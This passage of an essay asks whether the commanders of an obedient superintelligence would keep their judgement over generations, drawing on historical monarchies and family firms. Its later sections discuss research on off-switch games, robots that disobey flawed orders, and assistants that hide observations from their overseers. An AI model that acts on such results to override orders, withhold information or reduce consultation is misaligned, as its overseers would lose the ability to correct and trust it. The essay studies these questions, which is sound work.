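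Vaesen and colleagues also point out that the model treats a person's skill as fixed once they have copied it, although people improve with practice. This matters more for a commanding body, because a small group can make up for its size by practising more. Twelve commanders could do this and would have plenty of free time for it. But they would have to plan it, because the machine has taken over the work that gave earlier generations practice without planning.

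So a government can't use the figure of 83 to decide how many successors to train. But the criticism doesn't show that a small group will keep its skill. Successors can copy the best person only if they know who that is, and Plato's Socrates doubted that anyone outside a craft can tell. If they choose a teacher who is no better than average, the top row of the table applies however many of them there are, and they lose 4.4β in a generation instead of 0.5β.

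### When the machine makes the discoveries

The most serious objection to Acemoglu and colleagues' conclusion comes from Kallel and El Louadi, who think the weakest assumption in the basic model is that AI produces no general knowledge. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. They also point out that AI can make human effort more useful to others, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a report that colleagues can read. If AI adds enough in these ways, general knowledge can grow even while people study less.

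Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of their model. They add a term, here called *S*, for the general knowledge that the AI produces without human help:

*X*(next) = 1 / [1/(*X* + *E* + *S*) + *D*]

If *S* is greater than zero, general knowledge can no longer vanish. In the earlier example, a machine that contributed 2.67 in each generation would hold *X* at 4 even if nobody studied. A machine that contributed far more would push *X* close to 10, the highest level possible when *D* is 0.1. Acemoglu and colleagues say their main results still hold as long as the AI cannot fully replace the knowledge people produce. A superintelligence presumably could fully replace it, so the collapse they describe would not happen under one.

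But *X* measures knowledge that everyone can use, whether or not anyone has learned it. Russell worries about machines becoming able to act on knowledge as well as hold it. Once they can, *X* could be higher than ever while no living person understood any of that knowledge, and many decisions would be better than before.

Commanders' ignorance might not matter for many orders. A commander who tells the machine to end cholera in a port city will get a better result than any human health ministry could have achieved. He wants little more than for the disease to be gone, so he can see that the order worked without knowing what causes cholera.

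Other orders depend on wishes that people form only as they learn about a subject. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an investor, whose tolerance for risk is part of the knowledge of the particular case, and remark that people come to recognise their own needs while learning about finance. Someone who has never thought about what it would mean to lose half their savings at sixty may not have a settled view about risk for an adviser to discover. In the same way, the successor may have no view on how many farms he would give up to save a fishing village, because he has never thought about a delta in enough detail for the question to come up. He can still make the decision, but he might not stand by it if he understood it.

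Kallel and El Louadi are more hopeful about human judgment. They suggest that AI most easily replaces the recall of facts and routine procedures, and least easily the ability to frame a problem and evaluate an answer. People might therefore lose a lot of knowledge but get better at judging. That is possible with present systems, which leave people plenty to evaluate. It is less clear how people would learn to evaluate answers in a subject whose facts and procedures they had never learned.

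### Proofs that nobody has understood

Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proof checking as one area where AI can produce genuinely new knowledge, because software can test whether each result is correct. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that a theorem is true before any of them understands why.

The number of theorems proved would then be a poor measure of what people know. If the point of mathematics is to understand why things are true, solving a problem is only a proxy for that understanding.

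When only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a good proxy for human understanding, because whoever found it had to develop new ideas and then explained them to students and colleagues. A machine can now supply the solution without anyone developing or explaining those ideas. Similarly, in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people learn something of general value while working on their own case, and stop when the machine solves it for them.

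Beginners could lose the most. Graduate students learn to do research by working on unsolved problems, usually starting with modest ones. If a machine can solve those as soon as someone states them, a student has much less reason to spend a year on one and may never learn what that year would have taught.

Young mathematicians also benefit because they can question a machine about any proof at any hour, which few of their teachers could do with a supervisor. Whether they come to understand more mathematics than their predecessors may depend on how many still want to work through a proof they already know is correct.

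Commanders would be in a harder position than mathematicians, because software can confirm that a proof is correct but not that a flood plan is what a commander would want. Even in mathematics, a person has to read the formal statement and check that it expresses the intended question. Thousands of mathematicians can do that today, and nearly all of them learned the subject by working on problems themselves. Today's graduate students would ordinarily replace them over the next thirty years.

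## What hereditary rulers show about competence across generations

For thousands of years, monarchies have passed command from one generation to the next, usually to heirs who had not earned it. They are the longest record of what happens to competence when a small group keeps power. The record is hard to interpret because an heir's competence depends on four things: how much natural ability the heir inherited from a parent, whether the heir was chosen from several candidates or succeeded automatically as the eldest, education by tutors, and any practice at governing before taking power. Any of these could explain a king's bad judgment, but only education and practice involve the kind of knowledge that the commanders of a superintelligence might fail to pass on.

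### Inherited ability and the choice of an heir

Suppose the founder of a dynasty is 2 standard deviations above average in some ability that matters for governing, as about one person in 44 is. Suppose also that the correlation between parent and child is 0.5 and that the family marries people of average ability. Each heir's expected advantage is then half the parent's, so after *n* generations it is 2 × 0.5^*n* standard deviations.

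| Generation | Expected advantage (standard deviations) | Chance of being below average | Chance of matching the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| Grandchild | 0.5 | 30% | 6% |
| Great-grandchild | 0.25 | 40% | 4% |

The founder in this example was exceptional, and the descendants of exceptional people tend to be more ordinary. Their expected advantage declines without anyone forgetting anything or having a bad education. It shrinks towards zero but never goes below it, so this process would leave a dynasty with average rulers, not terrible ones.

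A dynasty that chose its heirs by ability could avoid most of the decline. Under the same assumptions, siblings typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the ablest of four would be about 0.73 above the family's average. If the family always picked that child, its rulers would be about 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5 standard deviations above the population's average over three generations, and would then stay close to 1.5. Most European dynasties instead let the eldest son succeed, which made a fight over the throne less likely.

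### Able and unable kings in Europe

European heirs usually succeeded whatever their abilities, so economists can use them to test whether a ruler's ability mattered. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *History's Masters* (*Econometrica*, 2025) covers 339 monarchs in 13 states from the late tenth century to about 1800.

They took their ratings from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded royalty in the early twentieth century. Woods graded each ruler's intellect as plus, minus or in between, based on reference works and national histories, and tried to leave moral character aside. He rated 123 rulers as clearly capable, 128 as clearly incapable and 88 as neither. He also graded how each state fared during the reign, considering its finances, trade, army and public order, among other things.

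The two grades correlated at about 0.62, but this doesn't prove that able kings made their states prosper, because Woods might have thought a king clever because the reign went well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding, which changed a ruler's ability but didn't depend on the condition of the state.

European royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of a brother and sister. The parents of Carlos II, who became king of Spain in 1665, were uncle and niece, but so many of their ancestors had also married relatives that his coefficient was 25.36%. He began to talk at four and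 walk at eight. According to a historian whom Ottinger and Voigtländer quote, he could neither govern personally nor choose his ministers and keep them in power. Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759 and had a coefficient of 3.9%, had a reputation for choosing capable ministers. Both kings left most of the work to other people, as commanders of a superintelligence would leave it to the machine, but they differed greatly in how well they could judge those people.

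Among the 238 rulers whose ancestry is well enough known, each additional standard deviation of inbreeding went with a grade for intellect about 0.3 standard deviations lower. The states of more inbred rulers also did worse. Dividing the effect of inbreeding on the state by its effect on ability gives an estimate of ability's effect on the state. For the overall grade, this estimate is 0.25 divided by 0.31, or about 0.8.

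| How the state fared | With one standard deviation more inbreeding | With one standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's overall grade | 0.25 standard deviations lower | 0.8 standard deviations higher |
| Territory | about 5% smaller | about 16% larger |
| Urban population | about 4% smaller | about 14% larger |

The estimates for ability are correct only if inbreeding affected the state through ability alone. A king in trouble might have married a cousin to secure an alliance, and so left his heir both a weak state and a high inbreeding coefficient. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that had built up before the parents' marriage, and got similar results. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain. NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?*, a summary of an earlier version with 331 monarchs, gives 10% for territory instead of 16%.

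Historians may still have rated rulers by their results. However, territory, urban population and inbreeding can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of a king, and the states of inbred kings still did worse in both territory and urban population. Woods also believed that marriage among successful royal families produced abler rulers, so his bias should have hidden the harm from inbreeding. It seems fairly safe to conclude that inbred rulers were bad for their states.

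It is less certain that their intellect was the reason. In Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History’s Masters*, a research assistant re-rated 171 of the rulers from encyclopedias, without consulting Woods. The assistant agreed with Woods on 98 and reached the opposite verdict on 20. One of the 20 was Peter III of Russia. Woods called him weak and dissolute, but later historians have judged him more favorably. Even where the two ratings agree, they could share a bias, because the encyclopedia writers also knew how each reign had turned out. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that about three-quarters of the effect of inbreeding worked through intellect and a much smaller part through temperament, but they treat this estimate as exploratory.

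The abler rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles when they did fight. Deciding whether to start a war is much like judging an order, since the king has to foresee what his army will achieve and what he would give up for it. The record of these wars is therefore good evidence that one person's judgement could matter to a whole country. But the differences in ability came largely from birth, so they aren't evidence that dynasties forget how to govern. A commander with an excellent mind who never learned about rivers might approve the same bad plan as Carlos II, but from lack of knowledge rather than lack of ability.

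### Rulers whom a parliament could refuse

In states that constrained their rulers, a ruler's ability made no detectable difference to territory or urban population. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on each ruler's power from 1 to 7, based on the years just before the reign, so that the ruler could not have influenced the score. They counted a ruler as constrained if the average score was above 4, which meant that parliaments or similar bodies could substantially limit the ruler. Among unconstrained rulers, one standard deviation more ability was associated with about 14% more territory and 16% more urban population. Among constrained rulers, the estimated effect was slightly below zero and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

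Before 1600, the ability of England's monarchs mattered to the country's fortunes about as much as it did in France or Spain. That link disappears for the period after 1600, during which civil war and the revolution of 1688 greatly strengthened Parliament.

This finding depends on few cases, since only about 5% of reigns (roughly 17 of 332) counted as constrained. Parliaments were also growing stronger mainly in north-western Europe, where much else was changing. But Ottinger and Voigtländer got a similar result using how often parliaments met, a cruder measure that covers more cases.

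A constraint on commanders could take the place of competence. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, a commander with a hit rate of 80% approved 4 of the 20 bad ones, and a commander with a hit rate of 5% approved 19. If a council must also agree, and it rejects 80% of the bad plans it sees whatever the commander thinks of them, an average of 0.8 bad plans get through under the competent commander and 3.8 under the incompetent one. The decline in competence then lets through 3 more bad plans, compared with 15 more without the council.

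The council will also reject some good plans, which can hold back an excellent commander. Its members have to be competent too. Members of early modern parliaments often managed estates or businesses and paid the taxes they voted on, so they didn't need to learn about management or taxes from the king. If council members had learned everything they knew from the same machine as the commander, they would probably miss the same bad plans, and the calculation would no longer hold.

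### Ottoman princes in the provinces and the palace

The Ottoman Empire is the best-known case of a dynasty that gave its heirs practice in governing and then stopped. A. D. Alderson's *Structure Of The Ottoman Dynasty* describes how, until the late sixteenth century, the sultan usually sent princes to govern provinces at fourteen or fifteen. Each prince set up a small copy of the central administration in his province, and a senior vizier, usually his old tutor, advised him. Suleyman I held three such posts between 1509 and 1520, when he became sultan. Princes also commanded troops, and some of them ran the capital while the sultan was away at war.

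A prince could therefore make his early mistakes in a single province, with an experienced official beside him, before he ruled the whole empire. But the arrangement also gave ambitious brothers soldiers and money, which they used to fight each other for the throne, and the winner commonly had the others killed. When Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had nineteen brothers executed in one day.

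Mehmed III was also the last prince sent to govern a province as real preparation for the throne. Later sultans mostly let their brothers live, but kept them in a part of the palace called the *kafes*, or cage. The throne increasingly went to the oldest living male of the dynasty. Suleyman II spent 39 years in the kafes before his reign, Ahmed II 43 and Osman III 51.

In the traditional account, this ruined the sultans and helped to ruin the empire. Alderson calls it "the worst possible preparation" for a ruler. Kırpık, in *Modernization Attempts to Şehzade Education*, writes that the quality of the princes' education fell dramatically. Kurtaran (2014), in *Osmanlı Devleti’nde Şehzadelik Kurumuna Yeni Bir Bakış*, argues that the result was a series of sultans with no experience of administration. He describes princes who saw almost nobody, had female servants as teachers, and took up crafts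 such as jewellery or bow-making to relieve their boredom.

Some evidence contradicts this picture, and part of it comes from Alderson himself. He warns that travellers and historians exaggerated the system, and apart from the sultans he finds only seventeen clear cases of princes in the kafes. Mustafa II entered it at twenty-three, after a good education at court. Selim III had so much freedom under his uncle that he corresponded with Louis XVI of France. Gamm, in *When is a 'kafes' not a cage?*, argues that the princes went on studying religion, geography and mathematics, and later attended classes with students of the palace school that trained the empire's officials. In Gamm's view, the only change was apparently that princes lost their provincial posts. Gamm also notes that Ibrahim barricaded himself in his rooms when officials came to tell him he was sultan, so presumably nobody had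 locked them from outside.

These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Kaya and Özkan Doğuş (2025), in *Son Dönem Osmanlı Şehzadelerinin Din Eğitimi*, take a middle position that religious teaching continued but the overall quality of education fell. The treatment of princes probably also varied greatly between reigns.

Some of the evidence is also circular. Mahmud II spent nineteen years in the kafes, from the age of four, and became an energetic reformer. Alderson presumes that he must have had some freedom, which helped to make him enlightened. Alderson is inferring Mahmud's upbringing from his later success and then using that upbringing to explain the success.

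The empire's history doesn't fit the traditional account very well either. Most historians of the empire no longer think it declined steadily after Suleyman. Its army roughly kept pace with its European rivals until the 1760s, and its bureaucracy grew. From 1656, a series of grand viziers from the Köprülü family ran much of the government and resolved its budget crisis. In *The Second Empire* (2009), the historian Baki Tezcan argues that the rebellions and depositions of the seventeenth century limited the sultan's political power. If he is right, the sultans had less practice than before but also decided less, so the empire could do fairly well under them, much as England could under a mediocre king.

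The change around 1600 doesn't show the value of practice by itself, because the dynasty changed how it chose sultans at the same time. Earlier sultans had beaten their brothers to the throne, which took some skill in politics and war, while later ones mainly had to outlive their older relatives. Decades of isolation and fear could also have damaged a man's judgement, however good his education. Practice didn't guarantee a good ruler either. Selim II governed provinces for 23 years before he became sultan, and Alderson still calls him "sottish". The Ottoman case modestly supports the view that schooling can't replace practice, but it is better evidence that a state can survive inexperienced rulers if experienced people do the governing.

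### Strict schooling in Qing China

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, gave its princes a much stricter education. They entered the palace school at about five and studied from before dawn until the afternoon, with only a few days off a year. They learned the Chinese classics and history, Manchu and Mongolian, and riding and archery. Zhao Yi, an eighteenth-century official who sometimes worked in the palace overnight, recalled seeing the lanterns of princes on their way to lessons before most officials had arrived. From the 1720s, the emperor also secretly chose his successor from among his sons.

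The Daoguang emperor, who came to the throne in 1820 at thirty-eight, had received this education since early childhood. In 1842, about two years into a war with Britain, he had to ask his officials how large England was, whether it bordered Russia, and whether a land route connected it with his territories in Central Asia. These sensible strategic questions showed that he could think, but he needed the answers before the war, and nothing in his lessons had prompted him to ask earlier.

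More practice in governing Chinese provinces probably wouldn't have helped him, because few of his officials knew much about Britain either. One emperor is too little evidence to judge a whole system of education, but his case shows that rigorous training can leave out what people will most need to know. The first commanders of a superintelligence could make the same mistake if they wrote a demanding course on the dangers they remembered and their successors taught it unchanged for a century.

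### Sons and daughters who inherit firms

Family firms are easier to study than dynasties, because there are thousands of them and they publish accounts. In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues examined Danish firms whose chief executive was leaving. Whether a family appoints a relative may depend on how well the firm is doing, which would distort a simple comparison between heirs and outsiders. To avoid this, they used the sex of the departing executive's first child. Firms were more likely to stay under family management if that child was a boy, but the child's sex should not otherwise have affected profits. When a relative took over, annual operating profit as a share of assets fell by at least four percentage points, compared with firms that appointed an outsider.

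The loss was larger in fast-growing industries and in those with highly skilled staff, possibly because chief executives there have to judge more work that they could not do themselves. The study didn't test that explanation directly, and skilled industries may simply have better outside candidates.

Pérez-González found a similar pattern among American corporations in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006). Companies that appointed a chief executive related to the departing one, to a founder or to a large shareholder became less profitable than companies that promoted someone unrelated. The difference was concentrated among relatives who had not attended a selective college. This could mean either that a good education helped the other relatives or that selective colleges had admitted the more capable ones.

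Many of these heirs had probably heard about the business at dinner since childhood, and some had worked in it for years. Growing up near the work evidently didn't make up for not having to compete for the job. Commanders who raise their children as successors might therefore overestimate how much the children have learned.

### What each generation still understands

In *The Muqaddimah*, the North African historian Ibn Khaldûn (1332–1406) wrote that a family's prestige usually lasts four generations, and explained this by what each generation knows. In his account, the founder knows what it took to build the family's position because he did the work. His son learned about the work from him in person, but understands it less well because he has not done it himself. The grandson relies on tradition and imitates his elders without judging for himself what they did. The great-grandson has lost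 the qualities that built the family's position, and believes he owes it to his birth.

The commanders could lose competence in a similar way without any change in their natural ability. The first commander, a former head of the river authority, has seen what silt does. Her successor remembers her talking about it. The third commander keeps the thirty-year limit on forecasts because commanders have always kept it. By the time the fourth takes over, the harvests have been good for a century, and he takes this as proof that people like him are wise.

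Ibn Khaldûn offered this as a rule of thumb and allowed for exceptions. Some dynasties lasted far longer, such as that of Hugh Capet, who became king of France in 987 and was the ancestor of every later French king until the Revolution. Long dynasties don't refute Ibn Khaldûn's account of knowledge, because a family can keep a throne long after it has forgotten how to rule. In his account, the third and fourth generations don't notice that they have lost their judgement. In his wider theory of history, they eventually find out when tougher outsiders overthrow them.

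### Appointed commanders without rivals

Commanders who appoint their successors can avoid the decline in ability expected when power passes from an able founder to their descendants. The ablest of a thousand candidates would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, well above the founder in the earlier example, and the next generation could choose from a thousand new people. Appointment also doesn't require commanders to marry their cousins or pass power to the oldest relative.

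However, somebody has to recognise the ablest candidate. If the commanders' assessments have a correlation of 0.5 with real ability, their favourite among the thousand will be only about 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the correlation falls to 0.1, the figure is about 0.3, little better than the founder's great-grandchild. A generation that had lost its judgement could therefore also lose most of the benefit of appointment. It might also prefer candidates who were loyal or pleasant company, as kings often did when they chose ministers.

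The evidence on practice and education applies almost unchanged to appointed commanders. An appointee who grew up with the superintelligence may be brilliant and well read but never have run anything. The finding about parliaments also applies, provided that other people have the power to refuse an order and know enough to use that power well.

The greatest difference is how past rulers found out they were wrong. A king who misjudged his army could lose a province within a few years. If he misjudged his finances, lenders could refuse him, and rivals at home were watching for weakness. According to Alderson, about half of the Ottoman sultans came to the throne because their predecessor had been deposed. The Daoguang emperor started asking about England because British warships were winning battles on his coast. Family firms face similar pressure from competitors and banks.

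This correction was crude and often late. Carlos II was king of Spain for 35 years. Ordinary people usually suffered more from a lost war than the ruler who had started it, and rebels also removed some competent rulers. But everyone could recognize defeat and bankruptcy as failures, even people who knew nothing about armies or public finance.

An obedient superintelligence could remove most of these signs. It would presumably win the wars its commanders started, or keep them out of wars they would lose. It could also balance the budget and uncover plots against them. If several groups each commanded their own machine, they might still have rivals, but the group with the better machine would probably win, even if its commanders understood less. With such a machine, even Carlos II might have kept his territories and seen his cities grow. By the measures Ottinger and Voigtländer used, his reign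 might then have looked much like Carlos III's.

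## Whether an obedient superintelligence makes competent commanders unnecessary

If a superintelligence could have made the reign of Carlos II look like that of Carlos III, perhaps commanders don't need to be competent. The argument is that commanders need to supply only their values, what they want and what they would give up to get it, and the machine can do the rest. It forecasts what each plan would lead to, explains the forecast in terms the commanders can follow, and warns them about anything they would regret.

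In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called half of this argument the "principle of epistemic deference". Under this principle, people should defer to a superintelligence's opinions wherever they can, because its beliefs are more likely than theirs to be true. A commander who disputes the machine's estimate of how fast a delta will sink will almost always be wrong, so knowing some hydrology mainly gives her a chance to make mistakes. The other half is that values need no such expertise, since a person can care about a village without studying engineering.

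This view can explain away much of the evidence about pilots and kings. Pilots need their skills because instruments fail, and kings needed judgment because their ministers might deceive them. An honest machine that never failed would remove both reasons. A novice would also no longer have to choose between rival experts, because there would be only one expert, and it would be honest.

Whether a commander's values are enough without competence depends on what the machine does with an order. It might carry out the exact words, show the commander the predicted outcome and ask her to confirm, or work out what she would want and fill in the gaps itself.

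### A servant that follows the exact words

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any physically possible outcome its user specifies. In his example, the user's mother is in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user specifies that she should end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

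In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky says that the pump isn't an AI and that he never meant to show that a superintelligence would fail to understand what people value. A superintelligence would know that the user wants the mother alive. It could still follow the exact words if its makers built it to, perhaps because they thought a machine that never interprets its orders would be easier to control.

A servant that follows orders literally might respond to "stop the delta flooding at the lowest cost" by diverting the river before it reaches the delta. That would end the flooding but leave the farms and the port without water. The commander could add that the farms must keep their irrigation and the port must stay open, but she has to think of every condition herself. A small loss of competence can therefore make her orders much less safe. Suppose a safe order needs twenty conditions and she remembers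 each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. Her order will be complete about 82% of the time. If she remembers each condition 95% of the time, that falls to 36%, and at 80% it falls to about 1%.

The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump avoids any outcome in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. A similar safeguard could fail in the delta without killing anyone. If the machine avoided whatever the commander would complain about, it would favour plans whose harm appears after her death, such as the dikes.

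### A servant that shows the outcome first

Bostrom suggests that an AI could predict the important results of a command and ask the user to confirm before carrying it out. He describes such a preview most fully for the decision to launch a superintelligence that would shape the whole future. A separate AI could show pictures of that future, statistics about well-being and the life stories of a few people in it. It could also point out things the viewer would never have asked about but would consider relevant once told.

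A preview of the dikes might include the life of a farmer sixty years from now, who hears the pumps all night and can't sell a house that stands below sea level. A commander who had never heard of silt would see at once that something was wrong. This is probably the best evidence for the view that values are enough, because she would catch a mistake that otherwise takes some knowledge of rivers to notice. The preview would have to run past the thirty-year limit an earlier commander set for forecasts, but a machine ordered to show whatever she would consider relevant could point that out too.

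A superintelligence that asks its commander to confirm plans still needs her to pay attention, understand what a one-in-four chance means, and imagine living with the result. As these abilities fade, she will probably still reject plans that end in obvious misery, but she is more likely to approve a plan whose harm is moderate or falls on many people a little at a time. She may also come to confirm plans out of habit, as people do when they approve one step after another.

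Katja Grace points out another limit of previews in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book. The future is too complicated to describe in a short conversation, so the machine has to summarise it and point out the details that matter, which it can do only if it can tell that they might bother the user. If it were sure that the user would hate the result, it wouldn't propose the plan, and if it had no idea, it wouldn't mention the detail. Previews therefore help mainly when the machine thinks the user might object but isn't sure, which might rarely happen with a superintelligence that knew the user well.

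Bostrom thinks that using previews would be prudent on balance, but he worries that people who saw every sacrifice in advance might lose their resolve, and that a future that exactly fitted their present tastes might leave no room for unplanned growth. He suggests giving the reviewer a simple veto for occasional use instead of control over every detail. A commander with such a veto would need less skill than one who had to redesign the plan, but she would still have to recognise a bad plan.

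### A servant that works out what the commander wants

Russell calls it "simply bad engineering" to build a machine that pursues a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes instead a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Researchers call this the assistance approach.

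Such a servant would treat the flood order as one piece of evidence of what the commander wants. It might know that she spent a fortune to save a fishing village and planted an orchard for her grandchildren. From this it could infer that she cares about more than the next thirty years, rule out the dikes, and ask her only whether she would rather move the villages or flood the neighbouring basin. It demands less of her than the other servants do. She has to have preferences and act in ways that reveal them.

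The effect of a commander's declining competence depends on when the machine leaves decisions to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Russell and three colleagues, studies this using a robot that can take a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person is rational, waiting never gives her a worse result, because she will allow the action if it helps her and stop it if it doesn't. The robot has a positive reason to wait if it is uncertain what she wants and she is at least somewhat rational.

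The hit rate and false-alarm rate show what "somewhat rational" requires. Suppose a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good. Let *b* be the machine's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad, *h* the commander's hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. If the machine asks her instead of going ahead, it avoids a bad plan with probability *bh* and loses a good one with probability (1 − *b*)*f*. Asking is better if

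*b* > *f* / (*h* + *f*).

Suppose a commander wrongly rejects 5% of good plans. If she catches 80% of bad ones, the machine should consult her about any plan with more than a 6% chance of being bad. If she catches 10%, it should consult her only when that chance is above a third. If she catches 5%, the threshold is one half, and the machine has no reason to consult her at all, because a plan that is more likely bad than good isn't worth proposing anyway. These thresholds would be lower if bad plans did much more harm than good plans did good, but they would still rise as she caught fewer bad plans.

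Later work on the same game also suggests this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if it is too certain what she wants and knows that she is irrational. If it is too uncertain, it waits for her so often that it is barely useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot dealing with a person of limited rationality will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain what the person wants. A superintelligence that had studied its commanders for decades might be fairly sure what they want.

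A servant that acts without asking can still be obedient, because it has no aims of its own and acts only on what it takes the commander's aims to be. She could order it to ask every time, but she would then have to accept the consequences of her own answers.

### More help, fewer decisions

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out how much a person gives up by insisting on obedience. In the paper's model, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. The person knows what she values but doesn't always order the best action. The more valuable an action is to her, the more likely she is to order it, and a single number sets how often she makes mistakes. The robot estimates what she values from all her past orders, then takes the action that looks best by that estimate.

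If the person giving orders never makes mistakes, the best possible robot obeys every order. Otherwise, a robot that sometimes disobeys gets her more of what she wants than one that always obeys, and in the long run this advantage is greater the worse her orders are. Milli and colleagues compare this with a self-driving car, which should let its owner take the wheel in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

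The commanders therefore face a dilemma, because a servant that compensates more for their missing judgement leaves them fewer decisions, while one that compensates less carries out more of their bad orders. Suppose 900 of a commander's 1,000 orders are the best available. A servant that always obeys will carry out the 100 inferior orders, and a servant that knows exactly what she values will ignore them. If only 200 of her successor's 1,000 orders are the best available, the first servant will carry out 800 inferior orders and the second will ignore 800.

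The orders the compensating servant follows make no difference either, because it would have done the same things without them. Yudkowsky writes that with a safe genie, "wishing is superfluous". Bostrom asks what people would gain by making a superintelligence wait for an order it can already predict.

A defender of the values-only view can accept all this and deny that the commander has lost anything, because what happens still depends on her values, which the machine learned from her. Someone whose assistant books the right train before she asks doesn't complain that she never chose it. This is a good answer as long as the machine has understood her correctly, but her incompetence makes her harder to understand. The robot in the model learns less about a person from each order when her orders are worse, so it takes longer to gain its advantage.

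A simple example shows roughly how much longer. Suppose the machine is trying to work out which of two aims a commander has. It starts out thinking them equally likely, then watches her make a series of separate choices in which each aim favours a different plan. If she orders the plan that suits her aim 98% of the time, two orders will usually make the machine more than 99% sure. If she does so 73% of the time, it needs about ten orders, and at 55% it needs about 230, which is more flood schemes than anyone orders in a lifetime. A superintelligence could also learn from her conversation and from how she treats her family, so it might not need the orders. But the example assumes that she has fixed values for the machine to discover, and her successor may have none about deltas.

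The machine's model of its commander could also be incomplete. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the things their person cared about. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant concerns erred towards obedience and still did better than blindly obedient ones. The researchers also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders, then checked whether its model of the person could explain them, and kept obeying if it couldn't. A superintelligence would presumably overlook very little, but if it did detect a gap, falling back on obedience would help only a commander who gave good orders.

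As a compromise, a commander could tell the machine to use its own judgement on small matters and ask her before doing anything irreversible. She could give that order without knowing any hydrology, and the machine could tell her that land rarely rises again once it has sunk. But someone still has to answer when it asks, and she no longer practises the decisions that the machine takes over. If her hit rate falls as a result, a machine that consults her only when it expects her answer to help will consult her less, and her hit rate will fall further.

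### Choosing an aim without knowing its cost

Someone who chooses an aim also accepts the losses it brings, whether or not she knows about them. A commander who values villages above everything else might change her mind on hearing that saving the last one would mean losing a third of the delta's farmland. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable to save the mother in the burning building if doing so killed the family dog or a convicted murderer, or destroyed every existing copy of a fugue by Bach. Few people have all the answers ready, so a machine that asked such questions would often be prompting them to form a preference rather than finding one they already had.

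One could reply that the machine can tell the commander what she would lose with each choice. If ten things matter in the delta, she has only 45 pairs to compare, which she could do in an afternoon. If she preferred farms to fishing grounds, fishing grounds to villages, and villages to farms, the machine would flag the circular preferences for her to reconsider.

This reply largely succeeds. She has to learn what losses her choice would bring before she makes it, but she needn't have known them before asking the machine. She does need enough experience to understand what a loss would mean, because "a third of the farmland" is only a number to someone who has never seen a bad harvest. She also needs the patience to spend that afternoon on the delta when the machine could settle the matter in a second. The people who used an AI assistant for fifteen minutes gave up more readily on fractions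 afterwards, which suggests that such patience can't be taken for granted.

### What an honest summary leaves out

Three summaries of the dike plan are all true: the dikes are the cheapest way to keep every field dry for the next thirty years; they will make the delta sink, ruinously within fifty years; and they save money now but leave the commander's grandchildren to pay for it. A hydrologist who read any one of these would ask questions until she knew the rest. A reader who knows no hydrology will probably act on the one she sees, so the choice of summary largely determines which plan she chooses, even though nobody has deceived her.

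*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that an assistant can have good reasons to limit what a person sees even if it shares all her goals. Hiding some things can communicate something that only the assistant knows. If she decides by immediate rewards, it can also reveal what she prefers. In the delta, for example, the machine might leave out the dikes and offer only the other two plans to learn whether she minds more about the neighbouring basin or about moving villages. The assistant may have another reason to hide things if she tends to decide irrationally. In an experiment with the model, hiding things helped the assistant communicate but also destroyed useful information.

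An assistant that hides things from a person to learn her preferences no longer needs to if she can tell it what they are. Commanders can talk to their machine, so this reason for hiding things shouldn't affect them much. But talking might not remove the reason to keep facts from someone who would misuse them, and that reason presumably grows stronger as the commanders' judgement declines. They could forbid the machine to leave anything out, but then its reports would be too long to read.

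Defenders of the values-only view can answer that ministers have always relied on summaries that leave things out. An honest machine could do better than any civil servant by choosing the ten facts the commander would most want to know if she understood the subject. She could also ask what it had left out and get a truthful answer.

The ten facts that would matter most to a better-informed version of the commander may be the best summary an ignorant commander could have. But a machine that can identify those facts can probably also predict which plan that version of her would choose, so her confirmation adds very little. Once she has lost her judgement, a machine that shows her the likely outcomes before acting is hard to distinguish from one that works out what she wants and does it.

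### Moral judgement as a skill

The values-only view assumes that people keep their moral judgement even if they lose every technical skill. The philosopher Shannon Vallor questions this assumption. In her view, people develop moral judgement through practice and can lose it when technology takes that practice away, which she calls "moral deskilling".

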